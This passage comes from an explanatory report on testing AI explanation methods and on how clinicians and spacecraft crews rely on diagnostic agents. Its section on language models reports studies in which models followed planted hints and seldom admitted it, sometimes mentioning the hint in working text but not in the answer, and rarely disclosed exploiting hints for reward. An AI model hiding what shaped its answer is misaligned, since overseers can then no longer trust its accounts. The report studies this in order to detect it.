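SHAP was the most faithful method but ranked third for matching the pathologists. A hospital that asked its pathologists to pick the best-looking maps would probably choose Grad-CAM++. That would be a reasonable choice here because Grad-CAM++ is nearly as faithful and much faster, but the pathologists' preference would be the wrong reason for it, since a map that outlines the tumour scores well with them even if the network used something else.

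Deletion tests can fail when several inputs carry the same information. Da Silva found that LIME gave low weights everywhere when tumour filled the whole image, because hiding one piece left plenty of tumour visible. Similarly, if the cabin had two airflow meters, removing either might change nothing, although removing both would. Testers should therefore also remove related inputs together. They should choose the neutral value carefully, because a half-blanked image may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the probability.

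A randomisation test checks whether a heat map depends on what the network learned. The tester replaces the network's learned values with random ones, usually one layer at a time starting nearest the output, and draws the map again. The scrambled network can no longer recognise a tumour, so its map should look very different. If the map still outlines the same cells, the method is mostly tracing edges in the image, and the original map is weak evidence of how the network reached its diagnosis.

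Testers can check stability by generating explanations for the same case several times, then again after changes that shouldn't matter, such as a little sensor noise. They count how often the same inputs stay among the three ranked most important. In pathology, explanations can change with the scanner, the stain and the institution, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. Stability is necessary, but it is weak evidence that an explanation matches how the agent reached its diagnosis, since a method that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable.

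### Planting faults with known causes

Testers can also create a fault themselves, so that they know what a good explanation should point to. Narayan and Martin, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, simulated a spacecraft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels, which spin to turn the spacecraft. In each run they weakened the actuators on one axis for a limited time. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to look for the fault in the telemetry, then applied LIME and SHAP to score the signals it had used. A good explanation would point to the command sent to the weakened actuator and the resulting force or torque.

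When the spacecraft began its approach to another spacecraft from the same position in every run, LIME ranked at least one correct signal in its top three in 73% of runs, and SHAP did so in 82%. When the starting position varied, those figures fell to 60% and 64%. With varied starting positions, LIME ranked a correct signal first in only 27% of runs and SHAP in 32%, so a crew that read only the top bar of the chart would usually have started with a wrong signal.

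The next table shows how closely the scores matched the ideal answer, where 1 is a perfect match. Narayan and Martin graded each run by how many of three difficulties it had: a mild fault that left the actuator at least half its strength, a late start, and ten or more signals. Easy runs had at most one of these, medium runs two and hard runs all three. The last column gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with missed faults and false alarms.

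| Approach runs | LIME | SHAP | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same start, easy | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Same start, medium | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Same start, hard | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Varied start, easy | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Varied start, medium | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Varied start, hard | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Both methods did well on severe faults but worse on subtle ones and when the classifier was weak. However, in a simpler manoeuvre, where the spacecraft only had to turn to a set orientation and hold it, LIME's score rose from 0.79 on easy runs to 0.84 on medium ones. Still, crews will most want help with subtle faults, where the explanations were least reliable.

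A planted fault tests the classifier and the explanation method together. If the classifier detected a weak thruster because the spacecraft was drifting off course, an explanation that named the drift would be faithful but would score badly. A low score therefore doesn't show which of the two failed. This may not matter to the crew, who want to find the broken part, but the engineers who have to fix the agent also need a deletion test.

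A bigger gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show what an explanation looks like when the agent is wrong, which is when the operator most needs it. Narayan and Martin explained only faults that the classifier had correctly detected, and da Silva measured the match with pathologists only on cancers that the network had correctly identified. Testers should also plant faults that the agent misdiagnoses and check whether the explanation gives any sign that the diagnosis is wrong.

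### When explanations disagree

Two methods can explain the same diagnosis differently. da Silva compared the maps in pairs, dividing twice the area they shared by the sum of their areas. The most similar pair, Grad-CAM++ and averaged LIME, scored 0.71. The least similar, Grad-CAM and LIME on a grid, scored 0.52, which means that two maps of equal size would share about half their area. The images and networks were the same, so the differences came from the methods. A physician who sees only one map does not know that another method would have highlighted a different area.

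da Silva suggests highlighting regions that at least two of the three most similar methods pick out. This would filter out the quirks of a single method, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks when the methods were chosen because they agree. da Silva also argues that the networks use medically relevant features, because the more accurate ones produced maps that matched the pathologists better, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation covers 15 combinations of method and network, but there were only three networks, so it is thin support for a general claim.

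A single method can also produce contradictory explanations. Some software explains each case with a short rule that holds only for similar cases, such as "if the reading is high and airflow is normal, the sensor has drifted". The display rarely shows which cases the rule covers, so a crew member may apply it to the next alarm, even though the software's rule for that alarm would identify the bed as the cause.

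Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, measure how often explanatory rules contradict each other. They count two rules as contradictory if they give different answers and overlap enough among the cases nearest the one being explained. In most of their tests, the shared cases had to make up at least 1% of the nearby cases that either rule covered. When two rules contradict each other, the software finds the one extra condition that best separates the disputed cases and adds it to the rule that is too broad. Across six public datasets, this cut the contradiction score by an average of 10.6% and barely changed the rules' accuracy.

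They then applied the method to a coal-cutting machine for which experts had already written rules. Whenever a rule extracted from the classifier contradicted an expert's rule, the software narrowed the extracted rule. The contradiction score fell by 69%, and the rules' F1 score rose by 15%.

These rules are better, but they may explain the classifier less well. Bobek and Mozolewski checked them against the true answers and not against the classifier's answers, so the results don't show that the narrowed rules still describe the classifier. If the classifier disagrees with the experts, the operator should know. Editing the rule until the conflict disappears makes the explanation more plausible by removing a warning. The contradiction score is probably more useful before deployment, when engineers can use it to decide where to look for faults in the agent.

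### Testing a language model's stated reasons

An LLM's reasons are text, so testers can't rank and delete them like pixels. The usual test adds something that shouldn't decide the diagnosis.

1. Run the agent on past cases and record each diagnosis and its reasons.
2. Add a hint, such as a crew member's guess, or change an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the possible causes.
3. Run each case again. If the agent's answers vary by themselves, repeat the unaltered cases too, to see how many would have changed anyway.
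4. Keep the cases in which the diagnosis moved to the hinted cause.
5. Count how many of those explanations admit that the hint played a part.

Anthropic researchers ran the best-known version in 2025, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed this 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so operators can't treat a thorough explanation as a sign of an honest one. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning only modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

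Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The share of cases in which a model admitted using the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models admitted using hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and hints that invited them to agree with the user, like the crew member's "probably that sensor", 53.9% of the time.

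DeepSeek-R1 was in both tests, and the lowest rate in Young's test is slightly above the 39% that DeepSeek-R1 scored in Anthropic's. These rates depend partly on what researchers count as an admission. Young found that three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. A designer should therefore use such figures to compare agents within one test, and shouldn't quote any of them as the rate at which a model's account of itself is true.

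Another of Young's results matters more for display design. Many models write a long working text before their answer. A keyword search found admissions of the hint's influence in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise this influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The difference may also arise just because the answers are shorter, but in either case an operator who reads only the answer will often not learn of the influence. An agent's software should keep the working text and search it for influences that the answer leaves out.

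Some researchers think the test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It measures how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the written steps, and finds that some of it does for Llama-3.3-70B. In the cabin, the crew member's guess might lead the agent to look up the sensor's service record, find that service is overdue and conclude that the sensor has drifted. The agent's account of the record would be faithful but incomplete. She would still want to know that it looked there first because of her guess, since it may have checked the bed less carefully.

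*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that explanations from models trained to reason at length mention the influence of such cues significantly more often than explanations from models without that training.

### The same tests on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", which sometimes named a wrong option.

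| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The hint was blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as an instruction. A physician's "I'm thinking pneumonia" might have less effect. Admitting the hint's influence didn't make Claude any better at resisting it, so an honest explanation can accompany a diagnosis that is just as wrong, though it gives the physician a chance to notice. An irrelevant pattern in the position of the right answers had almost no effect on any of the three models, so a designer can't assume that an agent swayed by one kind of influence will be swayed by all of them.

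Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning, then blanked out one quoted part at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the models came up with many of the stated reasons after reaching an answer. That is possible, but a diagnosis supported by four findings should stay the same when one is removed.

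Their other argument, that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, is much weaker than the evidence from hints. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, so the removals did more harm than good overall. They base the argument on a larger share of the wrong answers becoming right than of the right answers becoming wrong, but ChatGPT-5 got only eight of the 100 questions wrong to begin with.

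Five physicians and ten lay people rated the same models' answers to 30 questions patients had posted online. The lay people rated all three models about equally well, and the physicians flagged almost no invented facts. The questions with hints were a separate set, but these ratings show that a reader would be unlikely to suspect a problem.

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a larger test from 1,804 medical questions. They used seven kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user, an appeal to clinical guidelines and a reminder of the model's earlier answer. Each kind of hint pointed first to one option and then to another. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini-high, Llama-3.3-70B and the medical model Huatuo-o1-72B. None combined accuracy with safety as well as the researchers hoped. QwQ-32B came closest, more because of its safety than its accuracy.

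Their safety score combines resistance to hints with faithfulness, which they calculate as the share of all hinted questions on which a model both follows the hint and admits it. A model that never followed a hint would therefore score zero on faithfulness. A hospital comparing agents should look first at how often each one follows hints, and then at how often it admits doing so in those cases.

### Checking claims against records and citations

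Most of these tests require many runs, so engineers have to do them before deployment. During an alarm, the crew can check only what the explanation claims. For an LLM agent that keeps a record of its tool calls, a specialist or a separate program can work through these steps.

1. Split the explanation into single claims. "Airflow is normal and the sensor is overdue for service" is two.
2. For each claim about the equipment, find the tool call that supplied it. Compare the value, the unit, the time and the sensor's identity, since a normal airflow reading from before the alarm doesn't support "airflow is normal".
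3. For each citation, open the document and find the passage. Check that it makes the same claim, with the same conditions, about the same version of the equipment.
4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
5. Search the record for results that the explanation omits, especially any that favour another cause.
6. If there is time, change one result in the record and run the agent again.

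Designers tend to forget the fifth step because nothing in the explanation prompts it. If the agent read the portable sensor, found a high value and didn't mention it, every claim in its argument for drift could still pass the first four steps.

The sixth step tests whether the explanation is faithful, that is, whether the agent relied on the evidence it cites and not just whether that evidence supports its conclusion. If the agent cites normal airflow as its main reason for ruling out the fan, changing the reading to show no airflow should put the fan back in the differential. If the differential stays the same, the airflow probably wasn't the reason. Another LLM can do much of the sorting in the earlier steps, but it may accept a passage as support when the passage only discusses the same topic, so a person should check a sample of its judgments.

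### Should the agent be interpretable by design?

Some researchers think designers should avoid the need for all this testing by using interpretable models. Atakishiyev and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can understand how it works without a second method to explain it. Small decision trees and simple weighted sums of inputs qualify. The model itself serves as the explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful.

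*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the appeal with an imagined clinic that uses a score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. The score adds 1 for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) and 0.5 for age over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause outside the heart. Patients who score 2 or more see the cardiologist that day. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing scores 1.5. When her troponin result comes back raised, anyone in the room can see why her score rises to 2.5.

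The clinic then switches to an LLM assistant. A physician asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and the assistant replies that it depends on the overall picture. The reply sounds reasonable, but it gives her no specific prediction to check. Pafla and colleagues wrote the dialogue, so it isn't evidence of how often real assistants answer like this. It does suggest a quick test, though. Operators can ask the agent what would happen if one reading changed, then change that reading and see whether the agent was right.

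Like a rule trace, the simple score can't show mistakes made by a neural network that reads the heart tracing. The score's weights may also be wrong, even though they are easy to read. For images, designers can build networks that compare parts of a new image with typical examples from training. Da Silva notes that these can be competitively accurate, but that adopting one means redesigning and retraining the model, which is a serious obstacle for a hospital whose current system is already approved.

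Others accept imperfect explanations as long as people can check them. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a model's written reasoning can be very informative for people monitoring it even when it isn't a complete record of the computation. Pafla and colleagues are closer to this position than their example suggests. They object to open-ended chat, where changing a fact has no predictable effect, and don't claim that linear models are good and LLMs bad.

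In the cabin, designers can get much of both by having the LLM read the maintenance log and talk to the crew while a short program stores the table of causes and signs and does the multiplication. Young describes a general version, in which a model translates a question into a program whose steps anyone can verify, and notes that it doesn't work for questions nobody can translate that way. The translation is easy with three known causes and a handful of readings, but for a chest scan or a fault nobody has listed, the physician or crew will probably have to make do with claims they can check.

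Such claims can be useful even when they are unfaithful. The crew can check whether "a high reading on the portable sensor would point to the bed" is true, whatever led the agent to write it, and act on the result. But checking claims only catches false statements. Everything the agent told the crew member about the sensor was true, so checking it would not have revealed that her own guess was the reason for the diagnosis. To find that out, somebody has to delete her remark, run the agent again and see whether the diagnosis changes.

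## Arranging who judges first, and training the team

Checking an agent's claims takes effort, and an operator with three other alarms may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. A sound explanation then changes nothing, because nobody tests it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice of this kind and not as an unavoidable bias. On their account, a person can engage with the task, either by solving it herself or by checking the agent's answer, or she can simply accept the answer. Accepting takes no effort but risks an error. In simplified form, she checks when

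q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the agent is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss she avoids by catching it, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose the agent is wrong 20% of the time, a check reveals half of its errors, and catching an error saves 9 units of loss. Each check then saves 0.9 units on average. If the agent improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check saves 0.09. A crew member who considers the effort of checking equivalent to a loss of 0.3 units should check the first agent but not the second, although each error does as much harm as before. This may partly explain why, as Lee and See reported, busy people caught fewer failures when automation was highly reliable. An explanation can help by making the check easier or by helping it reveal more errors.

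Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit from four options, helped by a simulated AI whose suggestions were right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, with 340 people, half saw only the suggestion and half also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, because following a coloured line is far less work than solving a maze that size.

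Other experiments varied the effort of checking the AI's answer and the reward for a correct one. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them square by square. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

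Explanations had an advantage in the mazes because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. A diagnosing agent that wrongly blames the sensor may give reasons that are all true, so checking them may not reveal the mistake.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. The paper sorts 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw the AI's answers and confidence without explanations.

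The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when they already knew the results. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and reading questions, where a person can trace or look up the answer. The one clinical task on the list, treating sepsis, was among the failures. Operators usually can't confirm a diagnosis this directly at the bedside, although the portable sensor in the cabin comes close to allowing it.

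Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to such decisions. That seems right when the operator can check the diagnosis itself. When she can't, she has to judge how much weight it deserves, which depends heavily on whether the agent based it on the telemetry or on her own passing remark. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also favour verification over after-the-fact explanations, but they mean having qualified experts test the agent against known outcomes. Such tests can establish how good an agent is overall, but a commander still has to decide how to respond to a particular alarm.

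### Six ways to arrange the work

Designers can also change when the operator meets the agent's answer. In the cabin, the choices look like this.

- **Agent first.** The alarm sounds, the agent shows drift at 51% and a saturated bed at 46%, and the commander accepts or rejects its ranking.
- **Person first.** She records her own diagnosis from the readings, then sees the agent's, and may revise hers.
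- **On request.** She sees the readings, and the agent's answer and explanation appear only if she asks.
- **Forced delay.** The agent withholds its answer for a fixed time while she studies the readings.
- **Evidence for and against.** She names a cause, the agent shows what supports and what contradicts it, and she tries another.
- **Referral.** If the agent's confidence is below a set level, the software sends the case to a second person, who should judge it before seeing what the first one thought.

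| Arrangement | Time it costs | Error it prevents | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent first | Only the reading | Overlooking a cause that the agent found | Fixing on the agent's wrong answer |
| Person first | A full diagnosis by hand | Adopting a wrong answer before thinking | Clinging to her own wrong answer |
| On request | A click, then the reading | Rejecting advice because it was unwelcome | Never asking when she is wrong but sure |
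| Forced delay | The delay, in every case | Accepting at a glance | Late action in an emergency |
| Evidence for and against | Minutes, more with each cause | Ignoring evidence for rival causes | Skimming, or missing a cause that nobody names |
| Referral | The second person's time, and 40 minutes or more if she is on Earth | Acting alone on a shaky diagnosis | Letting confident errors through |

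The entries in this section rest partly on reasoning rather than on studies. The best-studied question is whether the agent or the person should judge first. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which people who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident, but also more likely to anchor on it, or give it too much weight. Physicians, too, deferred particularly strongly to an LLM's explanations when these came first, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

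The drawback of having the person judge first is that they may then underuse good advice from the AI. Le and colleagues cite work in which radiologists who judged X-rays first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. They disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. When they changed their minds, 9% of the changes were from a right answer to a wrong one, even though the AI was right. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to accept the AI's advice.

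Referral depends on the agent reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If the overconfident agent from the earlier calibration example referred every diagnosis below 80% confidence, 30 of its 70 wrong diagnoses would never reach the second person. The operator might then assume those diagnoses were safe because they weren't referred.

### Making people think first

The best-known experiment on forcing people to think is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which used a simulated AI. Participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some versions with a statement of confidence. Others had to click to see them, decide first and then update their answer,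 or wait 30 seconds. The paper calls these last three designs cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for interventions such as checklists that interrupt quick judgments. The results below come from 199 people and concern the choice of ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
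| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI still did far better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the table suggests this is because forcing also slightly lowered accuracy on the more numerous meals where the AI was right. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, a rough reconstruction from the table gives a drop from about 72% to 67% on those meals.

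A hospital or a crew might still accept that tradeoff when following a wrong diagnosis is the worse mistake. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button.

People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user ratings are a poor way to choose between designs. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. This was true for the complete task, but in choosing which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy hard thinking and from 9% to 26% for the rest).

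### Testing the operator's own ideas

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks the trouble starts with the recommendation. He compares two hypothetical friends. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking and gives you the evidence for and against it. His "evaluative AI" works like Prudence. It may help narrow down the options but doesn't recommend one.

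Miller's argument draws on research into how experts decide. They use intuition to reach a few likely explanations, then look for evidence about each. Good experts look for evidence against an explanation as well as for it. A recommendation interrupts this process by fixing their attention on one option. Of more than 100 people at a talk who chose between the two friends, only three preferred Bluster. This is weak support for the proposal, because the people in the meal experiment did worse with designs they liked. Miller limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore, which fits a slow rise in carbon dioxide but not a cardiac arrest.

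The cabin display could contrast drift with a saturated bed, as before, but only after the commander had said which one she suspected. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool for skin lesions that shows the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

Le and colleagues built a version from weights of evidence. For each possible answer, the display shows how much each input supports or refutes it compared with all the other answers. They also let the operator's own judgment of importance count:

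total evidence for h = Σ γᵢ × (weight of evidence from input i)

A physician who sees that dense hair on the skin has affected a result can set γ to zero for that input. If a crew member did the same for a sticking airflow meter, the failed fan would return to the differential diagnosis at 24%.

An experiment tested the display on lay people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices without a prediction. The third group judged more accurately than the other two. It over-relied less than the group that saw predictions, but under-relied slightly more.

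This success has two caveats. Because the researchers had balanced the data to make the three prices equally common, the price with the most total evidence was also the AI's prediction. Participants could in principle recover the hidden recommendation by adding up the weights. They also drew more on the displayed evidence than on their own background knowledge, which is odd for a method meant to support people's own ideas.

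*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reported worse results in a later test. The approach did not improve decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against. The cost-benefit account predicts this for people with little at stake. Evidence on every option takes longer to read than one recommendation, and removing the recommendation doesn't by itself give people a reason to read the evidence. Evaluative designs are probably better suited to specialists who have an hour and a reason to study the evidence than to crew members who must decide within a minute.

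### Asking physicians whether the AI is right

A simpler approach is to ask physicians whether they think the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan with AI Monshin, a system that questions patients on a tablet and lists ten possible diagnoses. Twenty physicians each read 20 written cases based on real patients and had three minutes per case to give up to three diagnoses. The AI's list contained the right diagnosis in exactly half of the cases. As the trust-calibration step, ten of the physicians also had to say for each case whether they thought the list contained the right diagnosis.

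Physicians who answered it were right in 41.5% of cases and those who didn't in 46%, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = .27). Sakamoto and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect a gain of 15 percentage points. Their 95% confidence interval, converted from cases to percentages, runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 13. The study was small, but its results make a 15-point gain unlikely, at least among physicians like these. They don't show whether there was a small benefit, no effect or real harm, and the study tested only one kind of calibration.

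The physicians mostly answered yes to the question. They recognised 87 of 100 right lists as right, but only 36 of 100 wrong lists as wrong. The step required them to judge the AI's answer but, as Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge, did nothing to help them tell right lists from wrong ones.

When physicians judged the list correctly, they gave the right diagnosis 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. A physician who recognises a disease will name it and also know whether it is on the list, so this gap does not show that better calibration would double or triple accuracy.

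### Learning from what happens next

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that physicians struggled to work out an AI's faults even when they saw every result immediately. The 223 physicians treated imaginary patients for an imaginary disease. A fictitious AI labelled half of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels had no relation to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

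| | Labelled high | Labelled low | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians' decisions helped hide the error. When the drug worked, they treated "high" patients more often, so more of those patients recovered. Based on the treatment rates, about 65% of "high" patients and 48% of "low" patients should have recovered. Anyone who counted recoveries by label would have thought the AI was right. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare treated "high" patients with treated "low" patients. This can't explain the second experiment, where the drug had no effect on recovery and physicians probably credited it with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

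Only the 105 physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability, and they did so once, at the end, so the study doesn't show that physicians kept calling the AI reliable as the evidence against it grew. Their ratings averaged 3.65 out of 5 and did not predict how often they gave the drug.

Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the system was experimental. That is a better excuse for the early treatment decisions than for the final ratings, which should have reflected 60 results. It should be easy for a crew to compare what happens with and without the agent's advice. They can carry out one repair at a time when the air allows it, and the agent's log can record the result whether or not they took its advice.

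### Practice, updates and fading skills

If operators can't rely on learning from real cases, they need practice cases with known answers. *Do as AI say* suggests a calibration phase before deployment, in which physicians work through cases selected to show a decision aid's strengths and weaknesses. How to design this phase remains an open question. Vasconcelos and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They gave participants ten practice mazes with the AI, two of them with wrong suggestions, because people in their pilot studies had behaved erratically at first. Participants were told immediately whether they were right.

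If the agent is wrong in half the practice cases, the crew will learn to distrust it even if it is usually right in real use. Trainers who include extra errors should therefore tell the crew and give the agent's true error rate. The errors should also be real ones from testing, shown with the convincing explanations that accompanied them. For example, seeing a persuasive case for drift when the bed was saturated teaches the crew what such a mistake looks like.

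General lessons about AI may help less. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which 44 physicians took 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors, then diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT available. Those who received suggestions with planted errors in three of the cases still anchored on the errors. By this account all the physicians had the training, so the trial shows that training didn't eliminate anchoring, but not whether it reduced it.

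An update to the agent can also make the crew's practice with it outdated. Suppose the old version is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and 15 of those errors are false diagnoses of sensor drift. The crew have learned to check every diagnosis of drift, so they correct those 15 errors and miss the other five. The new version is wrong in only 12 cases. Two are false diagnoses of drift, and ten are false diagnoses of a failed fan in cases the old version got right. The crew still check only for drift errors, so they miss the other ten. The agent's accuracy has risen from 80% to 88%, but the team's has fallen from 95% to 90%.

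Engineers can check for this before release by counting how many of the old version's right answers the new one still gets right, which here is 70 out of 80. An overall accuracy figure would not show the ten new errors, which are the cases the crew most need to practise. On a spacecraft, until there is time to retrain the crew, it may be better to keep a weaker version whose faults everyone knows. A hospital that rents its agent from a supplier should find out whether the supplier can change the model without notice.

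An operator who always starts from the agent's answer gets little practice at diagnosis. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* suggests that AI support may lead people to hand over some of their thinking. It also cites Spatola (2024), who found that guidance from a chatbot did not improve results and warned that people who focus on efficiency may absorb such guidance too readily and perform worse later.

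As a crew member's skill fades, checking the agent's answers becomes less worthwhile. If the chance that her check reveals an error falls from 50% to 20%, a check that was worth 0.9 units is worth 0.36, and it probably takes her longer. She then has more reason to accept the agent's answers unchecked, and so gets even less practice.

Recording the operator's diagnosis before she sees the agent's gives her some of that practice and gives trainers a running measure of how well she diagnoses unaided, though it can't be the rule in every emergency. Real faults are also too rare on a long mission to keep anyone in practice, so the crew will need simulated ones, some with the agent switched off.

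## Measuring trust, reliance and team performance

If a trial records the operator's diagnosis before and after she sees the agent's, researchers can tell whether the agent helped or misled her. Many trials instead use questionnaires or report a single accuracy figure. These measures are worth collecting, but they can all improve while operators get worse at rejecting the agent's wrong diagnoses.

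### What the usual measures capture

| Measure | How researchers collect it | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian's trust scale | Ratings of 12 statements about the system | Attitude to the agent as a whole | Which advice the operator followed |
| NASA-TLX | Ratings of mental, physical and time demand, effort, frustration and own performance | How hard the work felt | Whether the effort was useful, since blind acceptance is easy work |
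| SART | Ratings of own attention and understanding | How well the operator thinks she understands the situation | Mistakes she is unaware of |
| SAGAT | Factual questions during a pause in a simulation | What she knows at that moment | Anything nobody thought to ask, and what she does with her knowledge |
| Accuracy | Share of final diagnoses that are right | The team's overall result | Whether the agent corrected her or misled her |
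| Time | Seconds or minutes to a decision | Speed | Whether she saved time by not checking |
| Confidence against accuracy | Her stated confidence in each diagnosis, compared with how often she is right | Whether she knows when she may be wrong | Whether the agent caused her errors |

Jian, Bisantz and Drury's trust scale, published in 2000, is the one researchers use most often for AI. Some of its 12 statements express trust and others suspicion, but its designers meant them all to measure one thing. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested this in *To Trust or Distrust AI* with 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted two scales, trust and distrust, better than one. A crew member can find the agent dependable and still be wary of it, which is probably a good attitude to an agent that is right 80% of the time. Averaging all 12 answers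 would make that crew member appear only moderately trusting.

SART, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, combines three self-ratings into a score: understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention). A commander who wrongly believes that the carbon dioxide sensor has drifted may give herself a high score while the scrubber bed fills up. SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, tests her knowledge instead. The experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks her for the current carbon dioxide reading, or what it will be in ten minutes, then compares her answers with the correct ones. In a study of a diagnostic agent, the experimenter could usefully ask her which causes are still possible. However, the pauses interrupt the work and can't be used in a real emergency.

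In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues used Jian's scale, NASA-TLX and SART with 12 people, counted the faults they resolved and timed them. These measures are sensible for an early test, but none would show what people did when the assistant was wrong.

### Why trust scores can't stand in for reliance

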